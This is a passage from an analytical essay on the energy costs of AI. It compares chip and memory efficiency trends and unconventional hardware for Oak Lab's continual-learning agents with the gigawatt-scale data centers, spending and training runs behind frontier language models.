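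The faster trend comes partly from using shorter numbers, and chip designers can't shorten them much further. At a 2024 workshop covered in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that the efficiency of AI hardware rose 1,250-fold between 2012 and 2024, doubling every 14 months. Smaller transistors contributed little. The main sources were the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers and instructions that do more work at once, and Dally considers both largely exhausted. He expects the next gains to come from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. In any case, four-bit weights would round away most of an Oak agent's updates.

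At a fixed precision, progress has slowed. In Zheng and colleagues' figures, a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years and threefold in the next four. At the more recent rate, a 100-fold gain would take about 17 years. Supercomputers have improved at much the same pace. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best efficiency rose from 4.5 to 65.4 billion operations per joule between 2013 and 2023. That is about a 15-fold gain in a decade, compared with the 100-fold gain predicted by Sutton's rule.

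Nvidia's newest design, Rubin, doesn't clearly restore the old pace. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) points out that Rubin doesn't strictly beat the previous generation in operations per joule, because power per chip rose from about 1,000 watts to between 1,800 and 2,300.

Some evidence favors Sutton. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared language models on hardware suited to local use and found that newer accelerators gave 5.9 times as much accuracy per joule after 16 months. Accuracy per watt rose only 1.7-fold; the difference arises because newer chips finish each query sooner. The per-joule figure is more relevant to an Oak agent, which has a fixed amount of energy for each step. But 16 months cover only one or two generations of chips, and the same pace for ten years would multiply efficiency by about 600,000, far beyond any estimate of what ordinary chips can reach.

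Most of these trends also rely on manufacturers' ratings. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that peak operations per watt do not predict how much energy a real workload will use, mainly because moving data uses most of that energy.

### Memory improves more slowly

Memory traffic takes most of the power in an agent that updates all its weights, so the forecast depends mostly on improvements in memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory has grown more slowly than computing speed, which doubles about every 2.3 years. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that DRAM's cost per byte has been flat for over a decade and that manufacturers can no longer shrink SRAM cells.

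The evidence on energy covers only a few generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that data-center chips use. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured three of Nvidia's H200 processors. On average, the memory drew as much as 248 watts while delivering about 4.5 terabytes a second, or roughly 6.9 picojoules a bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new processor, cites a reported 3.44 picojoules a bit for the same type of memory. The two figures differ by a factor of two, which is a good reason to prefer measurements.

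Olgun and colleagues also used their measurements to model the next generation, HBM4, which would use 3.7% to 9.5% less energy per bit at the same speed. The model accounts for HBM4's lower voltages but leaves out improvements in manufacturing, so it doesn't rule out the larger savings that manufacturers claim. Samsung's *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* claims a 40% improvement in power efficiency for HBM4. TrendForce's *SK hynix Ships 12-High HBM4E Samples, Boosts Bandwidth to 16Gbps* (2026) reports that SK hynix claims an improvement of more than 20% for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

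The table applies each rate to Sutton's 2,000 watts. The rows for memory assume a new generation every two years.

| Rate of improvement | Gain per year | Power after ten years | Years to a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months (Sutton) | 59% | 20 W | 10 |
| AI chips, lowest precision available | 72% | 9 W | 8.5 |
| AI chips, 16-bit, 2016–2024 trend | 45% | 49 W | 12 |
| Leading AI chips, Epoch AI's 40% | 40% | 69 W | 14 |
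| A100 to B200, 16-bit, 2020–2024 | 31% | 139 W | 17 |
| Memory, at Samsung's claimed 40% per generation | 18% | 372 W | 27 |
| Memory, at SK hynix's claimed 20% per generation | 10% | 804 W | 51 |

If the low-power DRAM in the earlier power budget improved at the rates claimed for HBM, memory traffic would fall from 2,240 watts to between about 400 and 900 watts by 2036. But an agent that uses 10 billion weights per step and changes a billion of them needs only 8 watts for memory traffic with today's chips. The algorithm therefore reduces this power 280-fold, compared with a factor of 2.5 to 5 from ten years of better memory. Javed made his forecast conditional on "the right algorithms", which matter far more here than Moore's law.

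### How far physics allows chips to improve

Most of the energy in a modern chip goes into moving electric charge along wires. A wire stores charge in proportion to its capacitance $C$, and changing its voltage by $V$ turns this much energy into heat:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}CV^2.$$

A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter, and Ho and colleagues found that this figure hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, switching one centimeter of wire takes about 0.5 picojoules, so moving an 8-bit weight that far takes about 4 picojoules if all eight bits switch. That is about nine times the B200's rated energy for multiplying by the weight and adding the result.

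Engineers can lower the voltage or shorten the wires. Halving the voltage would save three-quarters of the energy, but at low voltages transistors switch slowly and leak current. Ho and colleagues discuss estimates that put a practical minimum between 0.2 and 0.5 volts. *RPU* proposes smaller memory stacks with shorter wires, which would use 1.45 picojoules a bit. Each stack would hold only 768 megabytes, so a terabyte would take about 1,300 of them, and a gigabyte would cost 1.81 times as much as in standard HBM. Optical links avoid charging long wires, and their energy use doesn't depend on distance. Miloš Popovic of the optical chip company Ayar Labs told the National Academies workshop that manufacturers would need another two or three years before the links could have a large effect.

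Landauer's principle sets a more basic limit: erasing a bit takes at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of energy, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Reading a bit from low-power DRAM takes over a billion times as much, so this limit won't constrain an Oak agent for a long time. Real transistors would reach a limit much sooner, because each needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably, and even a 4-bit multiplication switches at least about 30 of them.

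Ho and colleagues combined estimates of the energy used by transistors and wires to calculate how efficient CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, can become. Their central estimate of the limit is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. That is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, after adjusting for precision, and about 130 times that of the newer B200. Sutton's factor of 100 would therefore bring chips close to the estimated limit by 2036. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, there is a more than 40% chance that the actual limit is too low to allow that improvement.

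The estimate also treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical, so it doesn't imply that fetching weights from separate memory chips can improve 130-fold. It excludes analog chips and chips that compute inside memory. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much higher floor for CMOS, about 100 femtojoules per operation, and cites Ho and colleagues for it. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out to 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and about 3.4 for a 16-bit one. The peak rating for Nvidia's Rubin in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* implies 40 femtojoules per operation, which is already below the 100-femtojoule floor.

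### Small computers and phones

The easiest hardware for Oak Lab to use is a small computer with a graphics processor. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, which the company sells for robots, runs on 7 to 25 watts. Its 8 gigabytes of memory can hold 8 billion 8-bit weights, or about 2.7 billion if it also stores the two extra numbers IDBD keeps for each weight. The Jetson AGX Thor, released in 2025, has 128 gigabytes but needs 40 to 130 watts. High-end phones have around 12 to 16 gigabytes and can sustain roughly 5 watts without overheating.

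A program running on any of these machines can change its weights as often as needed, and doing so doesn't wear out the DRAM. Phones are harder to use because manufacturers design their AI processors and software mainly for models with fixed weights. Nvidia's machines run the same software as its data-center chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* rates that software as very mature, and the software for Groq's and Cerebras's specialized chips as only moderately mature. Small computers and phones both store weights on one part and do arithmetic on another, so they still have to move the weights between the two.

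### Computing inside memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its conductance $G$ times the voltage $V$, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up:

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij}V_i.$$

The wire's total current is the weighted sum a neural network needs, and the weights stay in their cells. Converters then turn the current into a digital number for the next layer.

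Silicon Chip's *Analog Computers, Part 2* (2026) lists several ways to build the cells. IBM uses phase-change material, whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallized. Mythic's M1076 uses flash. Quanta Magazine (2022) described NeuRRAM, a chip whose resistive memory cells can each hold a continuous range of values, and reported its designers' claim that it is up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than digital computers.

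IBM's figures make a large energy saving plausible for predictions. Its 64-tile chip holds about 4 million weights, draws about 6.5 watts at full speed and performs between 2.5 and 9.8 trillion operations per joule, depending on precision. Using a weight once therefore takes between 0.2 and 0.8 picojoules, while fetching it from low-power DRAM takes 32 picojoules. A chip with a trillion weights and the same efficiency could make ten predictions a second on 2 to 8 watts. But it would need as many cells as about 240,000 of IBM's chips, and the estimate leaves out the power its idle circuits would use. IBM Research describes the chip as a step toward an accelerator for inference. According to the National Academies, Tamar Eilam of IBM said that another of the company's prototypes, which takes a brain-inspired approach to memory, was extremely efficient but could run only smaller models.

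Learning is harder for such a chip than prediction. Writing to a phase-change cell means heating it, and repeated writes wear it out. Updating few weights at a time would help here too. If each step changed a billion of a trillion weights, an average cell would change once every 100 seconds, and one that survived a million writes would last about three years. The weights the agent changes most often would fail much sooner. Magnetic memory lasts far longer. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) lists a figure of $10^{15}$ for one type, apparently the number of writes it survives, which would be enough for 3 million years at ten writes a second. But magnetic memory costs a lot per bit, and a terabyte would take over 7,000 of the one-gigabit chips on sale.

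Imprecision is a bigger problem for Oak Lab. Analog cells hold only a few reliable bits, their values drift, and writes rarely land exactly on target. Most of an Oak agent's updates would be tiny. Engineers can keep an exact digital copy of each weight and rewrite the analog cell only after enough small changes have added up. That restores the accuracy but brings back a terabyte or more of ordinary memory and some of the traffic.

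EnCharge AI avoids wear by keeping digital weights in SRAM during calculation and adding up the results as charge on capacitors. It advertises more than 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts. A large model doesn't fit in SRAM, so the chip still has to load the weights from DRAM. The design therefore saves energy mainly on arithmetic rather than on memory traffic.

### Neuromorphic chips

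Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of biological neurons. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a short pulse, or spike, when the total crosses a threshold. A connection's circuits use energy mainly when a spike arrives, so a network draws little power when few of its neurons are active at once. The chips store their weights next to the circuits that use them, usually in SRAM.

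Intel's Loihi 2 chip has up to a million neurons and 120 million connections, and draws about a watt. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips. By Intel's figures, it holds up to 128 billion connections and draws at most 2,600 watts. At that ratio, a system with a trillion connections would draw about 20,000 watts at full load, 1,000 times Oak Lab's target. An agent that used 1% of its connections at a time would draw less, but the idle chips would still leak current.

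Loihi 2 can change its weights as it runs, with learning rules that use information available at each connection and a few signals the chip sends to many connections at once. IDBD has this form in a linear model, because updating each weight requires only that weight's input and trace and the shared error. In a network with several layers, backpropagation has to send a different error to each neuron, which is difficult to do with spikes. Programmers also have to rewrite ordinary machine learning code to run it on Loihi.

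SpiNNaker2, developed at the Technical University of Dresden with the University of Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small processor cores of the kind used in phones, so a programmer can write almost any learning rule. But the chip has only 19 megabytes of internal memory and keeps larger networks in 2 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so fetching their weights takes as much energy as it does on other computers. A terabyte of DRAM would require 500 of these chips, which would use 500 watts even at one watt each.

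### Oscillators and random bits

Unconventional AI, founded by Naveen Rao, wants to replace digital arithmetic with electronic oscillators, circuits that repeat a cycle and influence each other's timing. A standard description is the Kuramoto model, in which the phase $\theta_i$, or position in the cycle, of each oscillator changes according to

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

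Here $\omega_i$ is the oscillator's natural frequency, and the coupling strengths $K_{ij}$ are the weights. A positive coupling pulls two oscillators toward the same phase. The input sets up the system, and the pattern the oscillators settle into is the output. Since the couplings are part of the circuit, a chip would not have to fetch them from memory.

The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reported in June 2026 that Rao expects a thousandfold saving in power. By then, Unconventional AI had raised $475 million and released an image generator, Un-0, which ran only as a software simulation. The company had not built a physical chip, so the saving was a projection. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) compared Un-0 with its own oscillator models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. Its models matched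 Un-0 with 1,024 oscillators and did better with 2,048 and 4,096. This suggests that oscillators can generate simple images. However, a system of 4,096 oscillators has at most about 17 million couplings. A trillion couplings would take a million oscillators, each connected to all the others, and the energy needed to move charge through that much wiring could become a problem again.

Un-0's developers set its weights in advance. *Autonomous Learning of Attractors for Neuromorphic Computing with Wien Bridge Oscillator Networks* (2025) explores circuits that adjust their own couplings as they run, which is closer to what Oak Lab needs. The researchers report that the Kuramoto model describes their hardware circuit well, although they fitted the model to voltages from circuit simulations.

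Probabilistic chips use electrical noise to flip units called p-bits randomly between 0 and 1. The weighted input $I$ from a p-bit's neighbors sets its probability of being 1 to $1/(1+e^{-I})$. The noise replaces the many operations a digital chip needs to generate random numbers. In October 2025 the startup Extropic projected that its design could match a graphics processor on a simple image task with about a ten-thousandth of the energy, again from an analysis of chips it had yet to build at that scale. A network of p-bits normally learns by comparing how often pairs of p-bits agree with and without the training data. A good comparison takes many samples, but an Oak agent has to finish each update within one time step.

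| Hardware | Power | Weights it holds | Changes weights while running | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 7–25 W | 8 billion | yes | energy for memory traffic |
| High-end phone | about 5 W sustained | 12–16 billion | yes, with limited software | heat and memory traffic |
| IBM's 64-tile analog chip | about 6.5 W | 4 million | poorly suited to it | imprecision and capacity |
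| Mythic M1076 (company's figures) | 3–4 W | 80 million | rarely, because flash wears out | wear |
| Hala Point (Intel's figures) | up to 2,600 W | 128 billion | yes, by local rules | capacity per watt and software |
| SpiNNaker2, one chip | depends on the program | 2 billion | yes, by almost any rule | memory traffic for large networks |
| Un-0 | no chip as of June 2026 | at most 17 million in tests | no | exists only in simulation |

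For now, Oak Lab would do best to use ordinary small computers. In its 25-watt mode, a Jetson Orin Nano Super can move up to 102 gigabytes a second to and from memory, enough to update about 1.5 billion weights ten times a second with IDBD. That is over a thousand times as many weights as the largest network in the streaming experiments. Specialized hardware would be worth the extra difficulty once Oak Lab had a learning method that made good use of a billion weights and the lab knew how many of them each step has to change.

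## What the gigawatts behind frontier models pay for

Oak Lab's next experiments could run on a 25-watt computer. The companies behind the leading language models buy power by the gigawatt. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 50 million times Oak Lab's 20-watt target.

### The largest sites

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by IT power, the electrical capacity the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. Entries marked "under" are inferred from a site's place in the ranking.

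| Site | Main user | Running, November 2026 | Planned | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, with Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
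| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could therefore have from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. The estimates exclude cooling and power losses. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowances for these would bring the totals to about 1,240 megawatts for New Carlisle and 1,320 for Colossus 2. Those totals are the fair comparison for an Oak agent whose power is measured at the wall outlet.

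Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but has no site near the top of either ranking. Its site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024, with the computing power of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Stargate New Mexico should have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). Oracle owns the chips there, and OpenAI uses them.

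The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, so computation per watt rises by about 43%. This is close to the 40% annual gain that Epoch AI found for leading chips.

### Running, leased and announced

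OpenAI says it had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but that figure comes from an internal memo by its rival OpenAI. Some outside forecasters expected each company to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

The companies have signed contracts for much more. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. A month earlier, it had announced a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, where it was trying to head off local opposition (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*).

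Other projects are further along. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, found construction well under way at Stargate Frontier, an OpenAI campus in Texas. In November the state gave the campus's power supplier a permit for 620 gas engines. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI plans to add 660,000 chips in 2026, bringing its total to 1.44 million, and is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to run them all.

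Some of this capacity will be late or never get built. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until the state had new safeguards. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) maps 76 large sites in operation and 20 under construction, along with eight projects that opponents have contested, blocked or stopped.

Anthropic's stock market filing shows how far commitments can exceed construction. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Estimates of its total computing commitments depend on what they include. Forlini (2026) gave a figure of up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to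 spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Mowshowitz (2026), using the same filing, put the total at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An amendment in November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, which run until 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

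### Total spending and electricity use

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). They expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter alone.

| Company | Planned capital investment, 2026 |
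|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The totals also include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. These four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

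The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centers, including those that don't run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world electricity use that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centers used 1.7% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by every major manufacturer through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including servers, networks and cooling. It calculated this by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5. Actual use was lower because few chips run at full power all the time and some had not yet been installed.

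Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) projects that all data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours that year, about 3% of world electricity demand and an average of 108 gigawatts. The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centers to triple in five years, or grow by 25% a year, after growing by 50% in 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, extends the recent trend of annual doubling and finds that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030. The IEA's forecast is safer for the next few years because it accounts for equipment shortages, such as the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the agency expects to last at least until the end of 2027.

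### How the power is divided

Much of this electricity powers work other than frontier language models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. Other uses include recommending posts and advertisements on social media, running open models, generating images and sound, and biology. In mid-2025, Meta divided its AI chips about equally between frontier models and recommendations.

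In a 2025 white paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI found that AI power went in roughly equal parts to training, research experiments and inference. At that ratio, OpenAI would have had a little over 0.6 gigawatts for each at the end of 2025. According to Ostrovsky, the long final run that produces a released model accounts for under a quarter of the research and development computation at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to tests of new ideas, failed attempts and models that the companies never release. If research and development takes two-thirds of the power, final training runs take less than a sixth of the total.

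Oak Lab will also need power for experiments, possibly far more than the 20 watts it is targeting for one finished agent in use.

### One training run

A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, uses 240 gigawatt-hours. This is a realistic round figure for 2025, when the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts and many lasted over 100 days.

Ostrovsky compares the energy for the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If that meant only household electricity, it would come to about 17 gigawatt-hours, which is too low. Training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to a copy of Epoch AI's model list in *Power & grid demand*. Even if H100 chips ran at their full 8-bit rating, the arithmetic alone would take 50 gigawatt-hours.

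The comparison makes sense if it includes all the energy Americans use, such as fuel for cars, heating and industry. That is about 80,000 kilowatt-hours per person per year, or 320 gigawatt-hours for the town. An estimate based on the chips is similar. The run would have taken about 330 gigawatt-hours if the chips ran at 30% of their 8-bit rating and the site drew twice their rated power, or about 500 if they used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their rating for that format. So 320 gigawatt-hours is a reasonable estimate for the run, and it would power a 20-watt agent for 1.8 million years.

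Newer models have probably taken more energy to train. If power and duration kept growing at the rates below, a training run of this kind that finished in late 2026 would have used about 1,100 gigawatt-hours. New Carlisle could supply at most about 3,000 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, if all its power went to a single run.

### How fast power and cost grow

The power for the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI explains this with three other growth rates:

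$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in computation}}{\text{growth in efficiency} \times \text{growth in duration}}.$$

Computation for frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, energy efficiency 1.4-fold and run duration 1.26- to 1.5-fold. With middle values, power grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. Companies are reluctant to make runs much longer because better methods appear while a run is still going. If duration grows by only 15% a year, power has to grow 2.8-fold a year to sustain the same growth in computation. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, assuming someone can build the power supply.

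*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs multiplied by 2.4 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, they rose about 460-fold between 2016 and 2023, when the data end. Jesse Cole linked to the paper in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment*, but wrote that costs had grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 2016, which would have raised them by only 18% over the same seven years.

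The study covered 41 models, each among the ten largest when it came out. Cottier and colleagues counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Its hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but the developer could keep using the chips afterward. If the trend continues, the largest training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

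Electricity is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. For four models that the researchers examined in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, electricity made up 2% to 6% of development costs, hardware 47% to 64%, and staff most of the rest. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, Grok 4's 320 gigawatt-hours would cost about $22 million. An efficient learning method would therefore save a large laboratory money mainly by reducing the number of chips it needs.

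This also weakens an explanation Sutton gave Sequoia Capital's interviewers. When Huang asked why companies use so much power if they could manage with less, Sutton joked that using lots of energy is how they show they're "real men". Javed said more seriously that other research groups don't look for a far more efficient method because they don't believe one is possible. That may be true of streaming learning, but the companies have billions of dollars to gain from looking for efficiency in general. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, though larger models and heavier use have outweighed the saving.

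### Why laboratories build at this scale

The main reason is that the gains from more computation are predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their prediction errors:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $L$ measures how badly a model predicts the next token, $N$ is its number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about $6ND$ operations. If a developer divides computation optimally between $N$ and $D$, ten times as much computation cuts the removable error by about 30%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by half.

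These are steeply diminishing returns, but a company can test the formula on cheap models before it pays for an expensive one. The formula predicts errors on text, but not which abilities a lower error will bring. Oak Lab has no such formula for its methods. Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued for methods that improve with computation, told Sequoia Capital that language models both support and illustrate his warning. They allowed enormous scaling, but they depend on human text, and the internet has a limited supply of it.

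Large batches make the scaling practical. A data center can divide a batch among many thousands of chips, have each calculate corrections for its share, and then average the results. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Processing that many in 100 days would require a rate of about 1.7 million per second. An agent that took in ten per second would need about 47,600 years, and adding chips would speed up only the work within each step, because each update has to finish before the next begins. An Oak agent would get more from a camera image than a model gets from one token, but the difference in volume would still be very large.

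Batching also saves energy. In the power budget above, a batch of 256 cuts the energy per prediction about 57-fold, and a data center that serves a popular model can easily fill such batches. Ostrovsky writes that ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. Each operation uses less energy in a data center than it would for a single stream, so the gigawatts come mainly from the amount of work.

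By late 2026 this approach had produced major results in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder. In October OpenAI published a method for multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ matrices in about $n^{9/4}$ operations, down from a previous best of about $n^{2.37}$. In November it added an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). In software, agents can often complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Demand for coding and other agent work helped raise Anthropic's annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

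Better training methods also contributed to these results, so the results don't show how much the extra power helped. They do count against one of Sutton's claims. He mocked the idea that a system that no longer learns could provide PhD-level expertise, but models whose weights presumably stayed fixed while they worked have settled questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Sutton could reply that people had already supplied the rules of proof. That reply works for mathematics, but less well for software, where an agent has to find out how an unfamiliar program behaves.

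OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep quadrupling their computing power every year for much longer. If they do so while the world's total triples annually, their combined share will rise from about 20% to 80% within five years. After that, they could keep the pace only if total AI investment, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, more than doubled every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

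### Whether released models stop learning

A language model with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads. The model computes and stores numbers for each token in its context window (the text it can use at one time), then uses them in later predictions. If a programmer shows it three examples of a company's naming rules, it can apply the rules to a fourth case. Developers have extended this ability with written notes. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to use a user's past conversations, and in September 2025 Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude write files and read them in later sessions.

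Notes work well for facts and preferences. They work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as pressing a stiff door handle, and the model has to process the notes again each time it uses them. Both limits support Javed's view that context cannot replace changes to the weights.

Cursor does change its weights after release. In a September 2025 post, its engineers described how they train Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The program gives the model a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model makes none. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

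$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to make one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor released new weights several times a day and needed up to two hours to collect data for each update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

This is reinforcement learning from real experience, with a type of algorithm that Sutton helped develop around 2000. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he thought Cursor had also been updating Composer, its larger programming model. Composer 2.5 took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, a twelfth of Grok 4's total. If Cursor updates it in the same way, the method isn't limited to small models.

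Javed called Cursor's method very inefficient, and the volume of data supports him. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, while an Oak agent at ten steps a second would have 864,000 experiences a day. His other complaint was that a programmer can't teach a private copy. Developers already have a partial answer in low-rank adapters, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. An adapter leaves a table of weights $W$ as it is and adds a small correction:

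$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. $B$ can be 4,096 by 16 and $A$ 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Each user can have a private $A$ and $B$ while everyone shares $W$.

Adapters also avoid much of the extra energy that private learning requires. Agents with completely different weights can't share a batch, so each uses about 32 picojoules per weight. If 256 users share $W$ and the chip reads each adapter separately, each user's agent needs only about 0.8 picojoules per weight. A data center could therefore run many personal models at about a fortieth of the energy per prediction, as long as each model differs from the shared weights by only a small correction.

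Training an adapter on new material can still damage old knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught new facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with an adapter. The researchers then gave the model a large table of memory slots, of which it reads only a few for each token. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts about as well, but its score on the old questions fell by only 11%. This is good evidence that using few weights at a time reduces forgetting.

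Google's researchers have gone further and let part of a model learn while it reads. Their Titans design, which they posted at the end of 2024, contains a small memory network $M$ that tries to recall earlier parts of a text. Leaving out a momentum term, its update for each token is

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M - \theta\,\nabla \ell(M),$$

where $\ell$ is the error in recall. The step size $\theta$ and the rate of forgetting $\alpha$ depend on the input, and the model learns in training how to set them. A surprising passage causes a large error and so a large change to the memory. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google extended the idea in a design called Hope, whose parts update at different rates. Both designs have something in common with Sutton's remedy of a separate, learned step size for every weight.

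Titans' memory starts fresh with each new text, so what it learns doesn't accumulate over months as an Oak agent's knowledge should. The Hope models Google tested had at most about 1.3 billion weights. That is a small fraction of a frontier model's size, but over a thousand times the size of the largest streaming reinforcement learning network described earlier. These language models learned their starting weights from large batches. Javed accepts this as long as learning continues afterwards.

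## Comparing energy per user, per task and in total

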